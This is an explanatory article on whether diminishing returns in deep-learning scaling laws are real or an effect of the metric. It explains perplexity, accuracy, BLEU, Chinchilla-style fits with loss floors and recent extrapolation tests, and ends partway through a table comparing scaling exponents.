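# Diminishing returns in deep-learning scaling laws, and whether they are real or an effect of the metric

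## What perplexity, accuracy and BLEU measure, and what diminishing returns can mean

A scaling law in deep learning is a fitted formula that predicts a neural network's score from the resources used to train it. Those resources are compute (the number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP), training data, and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Researchers have fitted such laws mostly to language models, and they usually find that scores keep improving with scale, but by smaller and smaller amounts. Forecasters of AI progress disagree about whether these shrinking gains reflect the networks or the scores. The three scores that come up most often, perplexity, accuracy and BLEU, have different limits and respond to different things, so following the disagreement requires some knowledge of how they work.

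### Cross-entropy loss and perplexity

A language model does not read text letter by letter. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict each token from the tokens before it. At every position it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, but only one of these probabilities enters the score: the one for the token that actually came next. Cross-entropy loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities. In the notation that Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, uses for N tokens x:

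L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose each word is one token and, given the words before it, a model assigns "really" a probability of 0.5, "like" 0.25 and "chocolate" 0.125. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.693, 1.386 and 2.079. Their average, 1.386, is the loss.

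Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here e^1.386, or 4. A model that gave every correct token a probability of exactly 0.25 would also have a perplexity of 4, which is why people often read perplexity as the number of equally likely options for each token. Raschka cautions that this is only an intuition, and in the example the correct token had a probability of 0.25 at just one of the three positions.

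Lower is better for both loss and perplexity. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. Neither has an upper limit, because the average loss can grow without bound as the probability a model gives to a token that occurs approaches zero. Loss and perplexity always rank models in the same order, but they space them differently, because reducing the loss by 0.1 always reduces the perplexity by about 10%.

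Loss also measures how well a model's predictions can compress text. With logarithms to base 2, the three tokens above have losses of 1, 2 and 3 bits, so a program could use the predictions to store them in about 6 bits. Pachocki (2026), chief scientist at OpenAI, relies on this equivalence between predicting and compressing in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and proposes perplexity as a common measure for comparing AI developers. The loss on real text should never reach zero, because people could have written many sentences differently and no compressor can remove that unpredictability.

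### Why two losses are often not comparable

The loss is an average per token, and the number of tokens depends on the tokenizer. If another tokenizer split "really like chocolate" into six tokens, a model that still gave the whole phrase a probability of 1 in 64 would have a loss of 0.693 and a perplexity of 2. That is half the earlier perplexity, although the model predicts the phrase equally well.

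Tokenizer differences are large enough to change how real models rank on perplexity. In *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, Taylor and McCoy ran models from several families on the same Wikipedia text. Mixtral's tokenizer produced 13.8% more tokens than Llama 3's. When Taylor and McCoy divided each model's total loss by Llama 3's token count, the perplexity of Mixtral 8x7B rose from 4.10 to 4.99, while that of Google's Gemma 3 27B rose from 4.74 to 4.90. Mixtral therefore moved from ahead of Gemma to slightly behind it. The distortion can be worse across languages. A tokenizer that wasn't trained on a script may split it into single bytes, and *Apples to Apples?* (2026) points out that the longer token sequence then lowers the perplexity even when the model knows nothing of the language.

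The usual remedy is to divide by the length of the text in bytes, which does not depend on the tokenizer. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion:

bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × (loss ÷ ln 2)

With their spaces, the three words of the example take up 22 bytes, so the score is 6 ÷ 22, or 0.27 bits per byte, for either tokenizer. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) show that bits per byte still depends on the tokenizer, although many papers call it tokenizer-independent. They consider untrained models, which spread their probability evenly over the vocabulary. These models have learned nothing, so a neutral measure should give them all the same score. Their loss per token is the logarithm of the vocabulary size, so it is lowest for the smallest vocabulary. In bits per byte, a larger vocabulary raises the loss on each token but reduces the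 number of tokens, and the two effects do not cancel. The vocabulary with the best score has about 24,000 tokens on English web text, 504 on Hindi and about 117,000 on Russian.

Perplexity also depends on the test text. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built Paloma, a benchmark of 546 domains of English and code, because good perplexity on one kind of text may not carry over to another. These dependencies don't undermine a scaling law fitted to a single family of models with one tokenizer and one test text, but they do weaken comparisons between laboratories, and between generations of models at one laboratory if the tokenizer changed. When OpenAI published the losses of its base models in November 2026, Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) noted that the chart may not correct for the new tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o.

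### Accuracy

Accuracy is the share of test items that a model answers correctly. Scoring software often grades a multiple-choice test without having the model write an answer. As Schaeffer and Koyejo describe the procedure, the software computes the probability the model assigns to each option, either as a letter or as the full text of the answer, and takes the most probable option as the model's choice.

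Accuracy therefore depends only on which option the model rates most probable. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.26, and each of the three wrong ones slightly less, gets the same score as a model that gives the right answer 0.99, although their losses on that answer are 1.35 and 0.01 respectively. A model can improve for a long time with no change in accuracy, and then gain many points as the right options become more probable than the wrong ones.

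Guessing among four options yields an accuracy of about 25%. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, Schaeffer and Koyejo's untrained models always picked the first option and scored 22.95%, because that is how often the first option is correct. Accuracy also cannot exceed 100%. A model that improves from 90% to 99% gains nine points, fewer than one that improves from 50% to 60%, but it makes only a tenth as many errors as before. Saturation is the flattening of a score as it nears the highest value the test allows.

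### BLEU

BLEU is a score for machine translation that Papineni, Roukos and colleagues introduced in their 2002 paper *BLEU* as a cheap substitute for human judges. It counts how many word sequences in a translation also occur in one or more human reference translations. The original scale runs from 0 to 1, though most researchers now multiply the score by 100.

The calculation starts from n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, the precision pₙ is the share of the translation's n-grams that appear in a reference. A word or sequence earns credit only as many times as it occurs in any single reference. Without that rule, the output "the the the the the the the" would have a perfect one-word precision against "The cat is on the mat"; with it, the precision is 2/7. BLEU then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions and multiplies it by a brevity penalty,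 BP:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

BLEU's brevity penalty (BP) is 1 if the translation is longer than the reference, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where c is the length of the translation and r is the reference length closest to c.

Papineni and colleagues give an example with two reference translations, "The cat is on the mat" and "There is a cat on the mat". We can score the translation "The cat is on a mat" against them.

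| n-gram length | Sequences found in a reference | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the, cat, is, on, a, mat | 6/6 |
| 2 | the cat, cat is, is on | 3/5 |
| 3 | the cat is, cat is on | 2/4 |
| 4 | the cat is on | 1/3 |

The product of the precisions is 0.1, and its fourth root is 0.56. The translation and the reference closer to it in length both have six words, so BP is 1 and the score is 56 out of 100.

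BLEU is a crude measure, especially for single sentences. "A cat sits on the mat" is a good translation, but it shares no four-word sequence with either reference, so its four-word precision is zero, which makes the whole score zero. The fragment "The cat is on" scores 61 because its precisions are perfect and it loses points only for its length. Papineni and colleagues knew of such cases and claimed agreement with human judgment only for averages over a whole test set, where most of these errors cancel out.

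Even over a whole test set, a translator is unlikely to score near 100 on BLEU, because that would require reproducing a reference almost word for word. On about 500 sentences of news, a human translator scored 25.7 against two references and 34.7 against four. BLEU's maximum of 100 is therefore a poor guide to where the scores of good translators or good machines will level off.

### The form of a scaling law

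Most of the curves in dispute are power laws, in which the predicted error is proportional to a fixed power of the input. For loss and compute a common form is

L(C) = E + A·C^(−a)

L is the loss and C is the compute. E is the irreducible loss, or floor, which no amount of scale removes. Many researchers read it as the randomness of the text itself, though strictly it is only a fitted constant. The rest, A·C^(−a), is the reducible loss. A sets its size, and the scaling exponent a sets how fast it shrinks. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−a).

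Some scaling laws have no floor. *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* compares an early OpenAI fit, which is a pure power law, with DeepMind's later Chinchilla fit, which has a floor of 1.69. The two fits behave similarly within a certain range of compute and very differently beyond it, so data from that range may not be enough to tell whether a floor exists.

In a made-up example with simple numbers, the loss has a floor of 2, the smallest model has a reducible loss of 1.6, and every tenfold increase in compute halves the reducible loss. The exponent is then 0.30, considerably larger than the exponents researchers have measured for language models.

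| Compute | Loss | Reducible loss | Perplexity | Gain in loss from the last tenfold increase | Gain per added unit of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 36.6 | – | – |
| 10 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 16.4 | 0.8 | 0.089 |
| 100 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 11.0 | 0.4 | 0.0044 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 9.0 | 0.2 | 0.00022 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 8.2 | 0.1 | 0.000011 |

On linear axes, this curve drops steeply and then looks almost flat, with four fifths of the whole improvement in the first hundredth of the horizontal axis. With a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which each tenfold increase takes up the same width, the curve slopes down gently but still flattens toward the floor. If both axes are logarithmic, a power law without a floor is a straight line with slope −a. A power law with a floor still bends on those axes, but plotting only the reducible loss, L − E, gives a straight line, because log(L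 − E) = log A − a·log C.

The straight line means that each tenfold increase removes the same fraction of the remaining reducible loss, so each gain is smaller than the last. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* criticizes the well-known graphs in OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws because the loss seems to fall steadily, without diminishing returns, until the reader notices that both axes are logarithmic.

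### Four meanings of diminishing returns

People who say scaling has diminishing returns may mean any of four things, and a curve can show one without the others.

The weakest claim is a *falling absolute gain*, meaning that each further unit of compute improves the score by less than the one before. In the table, a unit of compute between 1 and 10 lowers the loss by 0.089 on average, and a unit between 10 and 100 by 0.0044, one twentieth as much. Even a score that rises in a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis has this property. If accuracy went from 40% to 50% to 60% with successive tenfold increases in compute, the second ten points would have required ten times as much additional compute as the first.

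A *falling proportional gain* is a stronger claim. It means that each tenfold increase improves the score by less than the previous one did. The accuracy figures above don't show this, since each tenfold increase added ten points, but the loss in the table does, falling by 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and then 0.1. The reductions would shrink even if the loss had a floor of zero, because each tenfold increase would halve a loss that was already smaller.

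A *shortfall from the fitted law* occurs when a model scores worse than the law fitted to smaller models predicted. Suppose a laboratory fits the curve above to its first four models and then trains a fifth with 10,000 units of compute. A loss of 2.10 would be a small improvement but not a shortfall. A loss of 2.17 would be a shortfall, even though the model would still be the best so far. Checking for a shortfall requires the fitted law, the compute of the new run and a loss measured on the same text with the same tokenizer, which outsiders seldom have.

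Finally, there may be a *falling practical gain*, where each further increase in scale adds less of what people want from the model. Suppose that the last three models in the table can fix 5%, 30% and 80% of the bugs in a company's software. The improvement in loss halves between the two steps, while the practical gain doubles from 25 percentage points to 50. If the models had the same losses but fixed 60%, 70% and 72% of the bugs, the practical gain would fall too, from 10 points to 2.

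A main point of dispute is how closely practical gains follow the loss. In *AI scaling myths*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that scaling laws describe only perplexity, which is more or less irrelevant to users, and that new abilities do not appear with comparable regularity. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* also finds it unclear how a predictable loss translates into behavior. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied reasoning models whose parameters are public, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale with no fixed maximum. Among models whose base versions had the same perplexity, the index still rose about half as fast as it did for the best open models overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' closed models. But if usefulness can grow while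 the loss stays the same, a flattening loss curve alone cannot show that practical gains are shrinking.

Many people confused these meanings in late 2024, when Bloomberg reported that three leading AI companies were seeing diminishing returns from their expensive new models. The economist Scott Sumner discussed the report in Econlib's *The Importance of Diminishing Returns*. He offered the analogy that someone who has absorbed ten well-chosen books on economics and then reads a hundred more will not know ten times as much, and probably not even twice as much. The writer Gwern replied in the comments that this was true but not news, because the "returns have always diminished, right from the start", and that the developers had used the power laws that quantify the decline to plan their models.

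Gwern was interested in the possibility that something had gone wrong beyond the predicted decline, but what it was remained unclear from the rumors. A model might have predicted text less well than expected from the scaling law, which is a shortfall. It might have predicted text as well as expected but shown no improvement on benchmarks or for users, which is a matter of practical gain. Or the new model might have had only ten times the compute of GPT-4, compared with hundredfold increases in earlier generations, in which case a modest improvement would be expected.

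Gwern's 2024 note *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’* says that "diminishing returns" should mean doing worse than an extrapolation of the known power laws. Gwern's earlier essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* uses the phrase less strictly, saying that GPT-3's great increase in size "did not run into diminishing or negative returns".

The rule is useful because it turns a vague complaint into a prediction that a laboratory can check. But some critics object to the power law itself. They think using ten times the compute for each slightly smaller gain isn't worthwhile, even when every model lands exactly on the curve. Under Gwern's definition, they couldn't call this diminishing returns, so it helps to keep all four meanings and specify which one is at issue.

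All sides agree that absolute gains are shrinking. They disagree about what this implies, and the dispute has sharpened since Cotra and Denain (2026) reported, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, that the loss of OpenAI's models has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years. One view is that the diminishing returns are real, and that each increase in scale adds less understanding, as the fitted curves show. Another is that the levelling-off comes largely from how models are measured, through the use of tests with a maximum score and the choice of axes for plotting the results. A third is that the question has no answer until someone chooses a unit of value, since the same series of models can show shrinking gains in loss and growing gains in the work they complete.

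## The scaling curves measured for loss and classification error

Arguments about diminishing returns draw on a fairly small number of measured curves, most of them older than ChatGPT. Before 2017, researchers relied mainly on theory. Many theoretical results predicted that error would fall as a power of the amount of training data, with an exponent of 0.5 or 1, so that ten times the data would remove at least two thirds of the error. When researchers measured the curves on real tasks, most were much shallower than predicted.

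### Learning curves in four domains

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu Research trained networks to translate German, model English text, classify photographs and transcribe speech. They shuffled each training set and cut it into subsets, each roughly twice as large as the one before, spanning two to three orders of magnitude. For each subset they searched for the best-performing network size, and they scored all the networks for a task on the same held-out data. The experiments took about 50 years of GPU time.

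On every task, the error followed a power law once the training set was large enough. The exponents below come from the paper. The last two columns are calculated from them, assuming the error does not reach a floor.

| Task | Score | Scaling exponent | Reduction from ten times the data | Data needed to halve the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Share of tokens wrong | 0.128 | 26% | 225 times |
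| Language modeling, words | Cross-entropy loss | 0.066 | 14% | 39,000 times |
| Language modeling, characters | Cross-entropy loss | 0.094 | 19% | 1,600 times |
| Image classification | Cross-entropy loss | 0.35 | 55% | 7 times |
| Image classification | Top-1 error | 0.309 | 51% | 9 times |
| Image classification | Top-5 error | 0.488 | 67% | 4 times |
| Speech recognition | Share of characters wrong | 0.299 | 50% | 10 times |

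Language modeling improved far more slowly than any other task, and the later disputes center on it. The image rows describe the same family of networks on the same photographs, scored in different ways. Top-1 error counts a photograph as wrong if the network's first guess is wrong, and top-5 error only if the right label is missing from its five best guesses. Top-5 error fell much faster, so the steepness of a curve depends partly on the metric.

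Better designs moved the curves down without making them steeper. Two quite different kinds of recurrent network had almost the same exponent when modeling words, and changing the optimizer for the character models lowered the whole curve by about 5% but barely changed its slope. Hestness and colleagues found nothing that changed the exponent, but noted that a method that did would be immensely valuable for language, where the measured exponent was far below the theoretical one.

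They summarized their results in a sketch of a learning curve with three regions. In the first, the network has so little data that it can do no better than guess. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, this region extended to roughly 25 images per category. In the second, the power-law region, each new example helps. In the third, the region of irreducible error, the curve flattens because the task itself is partly unpredictable or some labels are wrong.

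Hestness and colleagues reached that last region only on toy problems, though they expected it in real applications too. On real tasks, they saw curves flatten for other reasons. Small speech models ran out of capacity, with a model of 1.7 million parameters no longer improving after around 170 hours of audio and one of 6 million after around 860 hours. A model with 87 million parameters stayed close to the trend up to much larger training sets. The language models also began to drift above the power law on the larger subsets, which the team treated as a sign of poor tuning. Larger batches and higher learning rates usually closed much of the gap. A plateau in a measured curve can therefore come from the model's size or its training, and a formula with an added constant will fit it well in either case.

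### Loss with and without a fitted floor

Three years later, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), extended the measurements to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They found that the loss fell as a power law in parameters, data and compute, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. The depth and width of the network had little effect within a wide range. The exponents were about 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute, each measured where the other two resources were not the bottleneck.

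An exponent of 0.050 means that ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. These laws let the loss approach zero, but each tenfold increase in compute still lowers it by less than the one before, so a loss of 4.00 would fall to 3.57, then 3.18, then 2.83. Kaplan and colleagues knew that a pure power law could not continue forever, because text is partly unpredictable.

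Tom Henighan and other members of the same group then added a floor. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) they trained the same kind of network on several other types of data, including images and video, and fitted a separate constant for each. After they subtracted it, the reducible loss followed a power law in compute. They interpreted the two parts through a standard identity for cross-entropy:

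cross-entropy loss = entropy of the data + divergence of the model from the data

The entropy is the unpredictability that would remain for a perfect model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is zero only when they match. If unlimited data and compute would produce a perfect model, the fitted floor estimates the entropy and the reducible loss estimates the divergence. In that case, a model close to the floor has learned nearly everything it can about the data, although image models that the group fine-tuned as classifiers kept improving as their loss approached the floor. The group plotted only the full loss for language, so it did not estimate the language floor, which matters most to the dispute.

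The entropy of text also depends on how much context the model has. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) describes mathematically how the loss of a model with a context window of T tokens tends toward the average unpredictability of a token given up to T earlier ones. More context never makes the next token less predictable on average, so a longer window can lower the floor. A fitted floor therefore applies only to a particular combination of text, tokenizer and context length.

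Classification error shows a similar pattern. In *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021), Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues trained image models with up to two billion parameters on up to three billion images and plotted the best error at each level of compute. The points followed a power law in the middle and flattened at both ends. They fitted

error = c + a·(C + d)^(−b)

C is compute. The constant d flattens the curve at the low end, because even a model with almost no training makes a finite number of errors. The constant c flattens it at the high end and implies that a model with unlimited compute would still misclassify some images. The largest model classified 90.45% of ImageNet correctly. Hestness and colleagues had pointed out that wrong labels in the test set can by themselves produce such an error floor.

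### Working through the Chinchilla formula

The best-known floor for language comes from DeepMind. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models to find out how to divide a fixed amount of compute between parameters and data. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Their formula has one term for each resource:

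L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The term A/N^α is the loss from limiting the model to N parameters, and B/D^β is the loss from limiting the training data to D tokens. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

For Chinchilla, the parameter term is 406.4 ÷ (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34, or 0.083, and the data term is 410.7 ÷ (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28, or 0.163. Adding the floor to these terms gives a loss of about 1.94. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so multiplying both the parameters and the tokens by ten takes a hundred times the compute.

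| Parameters | Tokens | Parameter term | Data term | Reducible loss | Predicted loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.247 | 1.94 | – |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.124 | 1.81 | 0.123 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 0.017 | 0.045 | 0.062 | 1.75 | 0.061 |

The gain halves from 0.123 in the first step to 0.061 in the second. Since the second step adds a hundred times as much compute, the gain per unit of added compute falls by a factor of 200. Perplexity falls from 6.9 to 6.1 to 5.8, and could never go below 5.4.

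Each hundredfold increase cuts the reducible loss by about half. Critics of scaling can cite the second increase's effect on the total loss, a drop of only 3%, while defenders can cite the halving of the reducible loss. Both figures follow from the same formula, but the halving depends on the fitted floor, and an error in the floor would change that fraction.

### How well the data determine the floor

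The formula was fitted to runs much smaller than Chinchilla. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) uses 123 of these runs, recovered from DeepMind's published figures. The largest of the 123 used 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, about one two-hundredth of Chinchilla's compute. With that run's compute and 20 tokens per parameter, the formula gives a loss of 2.24. The floor of 1.69 is more than half a unit lower, in a region where DeepMind had no data.

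Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues tested the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), after reconstructing the data from the same paper's figures. The published constants fitted the reconstructed points poorly, and the confidence intervals were implausibly narrow. Mlodozeniec and Frei explain that the intervals came from an optimizer that had stopped too early. In the refit, E rose to 1.82, with A = 482.0, B = 2,085.4, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The two sets of constants give the following losses:

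| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Loss, original fit | Loss, refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 100 billion | 3 × 10²¹ | 2.24 | 2.22 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁷ | 1.75 | 1.85 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The curves differ by 0.02 at the edge of the data. The refit has steeper exponents and a higher floor, so its curve falls faster at first and levels off sooner. In the third row, the original formula predicts a loss of 1.81, slightly below the refit's floor, which no model of any size could reach under the refit.

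One reason to prefer the refit is that it agrees with DeepMind's decision to train Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter. For a fixed amount of compute, the best division between parameters and data satisfies α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β. If the two sides differ, moving a little compute from one resource to the other would lower the loss. For Chinchilla, the refitted constants give 0.028 on both sides. The original constants give 0.028 for parameters and 0.046 for data, which implies that DeepMind should have trained a smaller model on more text.

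The floor, E, does not appear in that condition, so a laboratory can choose the size of its next model well without knowing it. Making that choice is the main practical use of the laws. *Understanding Scaling Laws in Deep Learning*, a 2026 review by Lilian Weng, likewise presents them as a framework for allocating compute between model size and data. Later work has found the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters fairly robust to the problems with the original fit. The estimate of the floor may not be as robust, but it has had far less influence on what laboratories do.

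More careful fitting does not remove the uncertainty. The usual procedure starts an optimizer from many points and keeps the formula with the smallest error. Mlodozeniec and Frei looked for other formulas that fitted at least as well on four collections of training runs: Chinchilla, Meta's Llama 3, and suites from Apple and the open Delphi project. They extrapolated to 300 times the largest compute in each collection. The compute predicted to reach the same loss was 14 to 146 times as high under the most pessimistic formula as under the most optimistic one. Some of this spread comes from the weakness of the usual optimizer, whose fitting error was 2% to 180% above the minimum.

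To separate poor optimization from ambiguity in the data, they also generated ten noisy points from a deliberately ambiguous curve, which has no floor and whose exponent drops from 0.47 to 0.33 partway along. They then fitted a single power law with a floor and used an exhaustive search to bound the forecasts of every fit within 1% of the best. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, those forecasts ranged from 0.12 to 0.24, while the true curve gives about 0.045. A single power law has a fixed exponent, so the fits approximated the slowdown with a floor that the true curve does not have.

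A similar puzzle came up in real networks when OpenAI researchers fitted scaling laws to sparse autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct a language model's internal activity. They expected the error to have no floor, because a large enough autoencoder can reconstruct its input perfectly. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) nevertheless reports that the fit was substantially worse without a floor. The researchers did not fully understand why, but suspected that part of the activity has little structure and is very slow to learn. The scaling exponent was 0.04 for pure noise and about 0.26 for activity from GPT-2. At those rates, ten times the parameters would reduce an error by 9% and 45% respectively. Over the range of sizes a laboratory can test, the slow part would look like a constant. If models learn rare facts or long arguments in text at a similarly slow rate, a fitted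 floor would include some error that larger models could still reduce, as well as the randomness of text.

The choice of training runs matters too. If every run uses the same number of tokens per parameter, N and D rise in proportion, and we cannot tell from the data how much each contributed to the improvement. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) warns against extrapolating from runs at only a few such ratios. Researchers have not agreed on the formula either. *Skaling* (2026) compares Chinchilla's sum with two alternatives, one of which raises the whole reducible part to a further power, on grids of 404 and 134 training configurations.

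A forecaster still needs to include the floor. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) describes a test that fitted formulas to the smaller models in a public family and extrapolated them to the larger ones. A pure power law predicted a loss 0.50 too low for the 12-billion-parameter model. Adding a third constant, the floor, cut the average error on the larger models from 22% to 6% for one version of the family and to 10% for another. The bend in the curve was therefore real, and large enough to ruin a forecast that ignored it. But a constant that improves forecasts over a limited range may not be the loss at which improvement stops. The Chinchilla floor is weak evidence of a limit on language models, because it lies half a unit below the losses in its data and moves by 0.13 when someone else fits the same data.

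### Power laws that change slope

The artificial curve above belongs to a wider class. In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero and colleagues describe networks with a formula that is nearly straight in segments on logarithmic axes, with smooth bends between them. With a single bend it is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f)

Here x is compute, data or parameters, and a is the floor. The reducible part has exponent c₀ well below d, where the last factor is close to 1, and c₀ + c₁ well above d. The curve becomes shallower after the bend if c₁ is negative and steeper if it is positive. The constant f sets how gradual the change is. Each further bend adds another factor of the same form.

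Caballero and colleagues fitted this formula to vision, language, arithmetic and reinforcement-learning tasks, and its extrapolations were often ten times as accurate as those of other formulas. The loss on text similar to the training data typically follows an ordinary power law. Scores on other tasks are less regular, and some even get worse before they improve, which a single power law with a floor cannot reproduce. But each bend adds three constants to the formula, and data from before a bend may show no sign of it. A flattening curve may be approaching a floor or a shallower segment, or it may steepen again.

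### Tests of extrapolation in 2026

Researchers have recently tested whether large runs fall short of the scaling laws by forecasting their loss from much smaller runs. In May 2026 Will Held and the Marin Community, an open research project, published results for Delphi, a suite of models that share one training recipe. The model card for one of the models, *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, describes a forecast that the team registered in advance, based on runs that used 300 times less compute than the largest model. The forecast was within 0.2% of that model's final loss. The largest model had 25 billion parameters and used 10²³ FLOP.

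The accuracy of the forecasts depended heavily on the method. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several methods for predicting Delphi's seven larger runs from only the 81 smaller ones. The Delphi team's own forecast was off by 0.018 on average, and a Chinchilla formula by 0.149. The Chinchilla error is larger than the 0.123 gain that the worked example showed for a hundredfold increase in compute, so someone relying on that formula could easily have mistaken its error for a change in the returns to scale. The best method, which used a machine-learning model to correct the formula's errors, was off by 0.009 on average and by 0.032 on the largest run.

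Microsoft's 2026 models extend the evidence to a system with 2.8 trillion parameters, MAI-Base-2. Microsoft fitted the loss at the end of training as

L(C) = 0.696 + 0.428 · (C/10²²)^(−0.177)

which gives 0.98 at 10²³ FLOP, 0.89 at 10²⁴ and 0.82 at 10²⁵. Each tenfold increase removes a third of the reducible loss. The floor is far below Chinchilla's 1.69, but Microsoft measured the loss on its own weighted mixture of text, so the two numbers say nothing about which model is closer to a limit. *Universal scaling law* (2026) uses the smaller models in the series to forecast MAI-Base-2's loss over the course of training, about 130 times further in compute. The forecast for the final loss was within 0.3%. It was easier than Delphi's in one respect, because the fit included three early measurements from the large run itself.

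In both cases the loss kept falling about as fast as predicted from the smaller models, with no shortfall. The tests span a 130- to 300-fold increase in compute with a nearly constant training recipe, which is the situation a laboratory faces when it plans its next model. They don't determine the floor that the loss eventually approaches, because over the same increase in compute the original and refitted Chinchilla formulas stay within about 0.03 of each other, even though their floors differ by 0.13.

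Accuracy has been much harder to forecast than loss, even on the same models. According to the Marin Community, Delphi models trained with less than about 10²¹ FLOP score near chance on the standard tests, although the probabilities they give to correct answers improve smoothly. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the largest Delphi model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model solved 25.9% of them. A standard curve fitted to the accuracy of models trained with up to 10²⁰ FLOP gave a prediction 13 percentage points too low, and including models with up to 10²² FLOP reduced the error only to 12 points.

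Van Adrichem and colleagues did better by making the test easier. They gave the models varying amounts of help, for instance by blending in the predictions of a stronger model that had seen the solution. With enough help, even the small models solved some problems, and their accuracy rose smoothly with both help and compute. They then fitted a curve for accuracy as a function of help and compute, using the models with up to 10²⁰ FLOP. With help set to zero, the curve predicted the largest model's score to within 3 points. The small models' results contained information about the later improvement, but their unaided accuracy was too close to zero to show it.

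## The case that diminishing returns are real

Critics of scaling can accept that the Delphi and Microsoft models matched their forecasts, because they object to the curve itself. They argue that each improvement takes so much more compute than the last that nobody can continue along the curve for long. They also argue that a model learns less of importance from each increase in scale, regardless of its cost.

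### What a small exponent costs

In *The Scaling Paradox*, the Forethought essay that criticized OpenAI's logarithmic graphs, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that improving a model takes steeply increasing resources. Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.050 for compute, which means that halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times the compute. If quality is measured as 1 ÷ loss, as Ord does, the compute required grows as the 20th power of quality, the data as the 11th and the parameters as the 13th. Computer scientists often call a problem tractable if the resources it needs grow as a fixed power, but the powers they have in mind are rarely above 3.

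Ord thinks the Chinchilla results make matters worse, because if loss has a floor, the compute required to reduce it grows faster than any fixed power. Halving Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.94 would bring it to 0.97, which is below both published estimates of the floor, so on those fits no amount of compute would be enough.

Ord's other main example is OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI published two charts of o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics contest for elite high-school students. One plots accuracy against the compute used in training, the other against the compute used while answering. Both put compute on a logarithmic scale, and the points rise along fairly straight lines, an improvement OpenAI described as smooth. On such a line, if ten more points of accuracy take ten times the compute, thirty more take a thousand times. Ord associates this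 pattern with brute force, such as a program that tries every possible solution one by one. In both charts, each extra unit of compute adds less accuracy than the one before, but each tenfold increase adds about the same amount.

GPT-3 used about 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times that of GPT-3. Ord says that people would normally hope for a perceptible improvement after multiplying their resources by 70, and would take the need to keep doing so as proof that things were going badly. With an exponent of 0.050, a 70-fold increase in compute lowers the loss by 19%. But Ord agrees that GPT-3 wrote plainly better than GPT-2, which weakens his argument because it means that a 19% reduction in loss can bring a substantial improvement.

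The physicists Coveney and Succi made a similar complaint in 2025, arguing that language models improve too slowly for the resources they use. *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (Succi, Coveney and Hansen, 2026) restates the argument and compares the models' scaling exponents with those of standard numerical methods used in simulations.

| Method | Exponent | Resources needed to halve the error or loss |
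|---|---|---|
| Typical grid simulation | 2 | 1.4 times |
| Monte Carlo (random sampling) | 0.5 | 4 times |
| Language models, upper end of the usual range | 0.1 | 1,024 times |
| Language models, lower end | 0.05 | About 1 million times |

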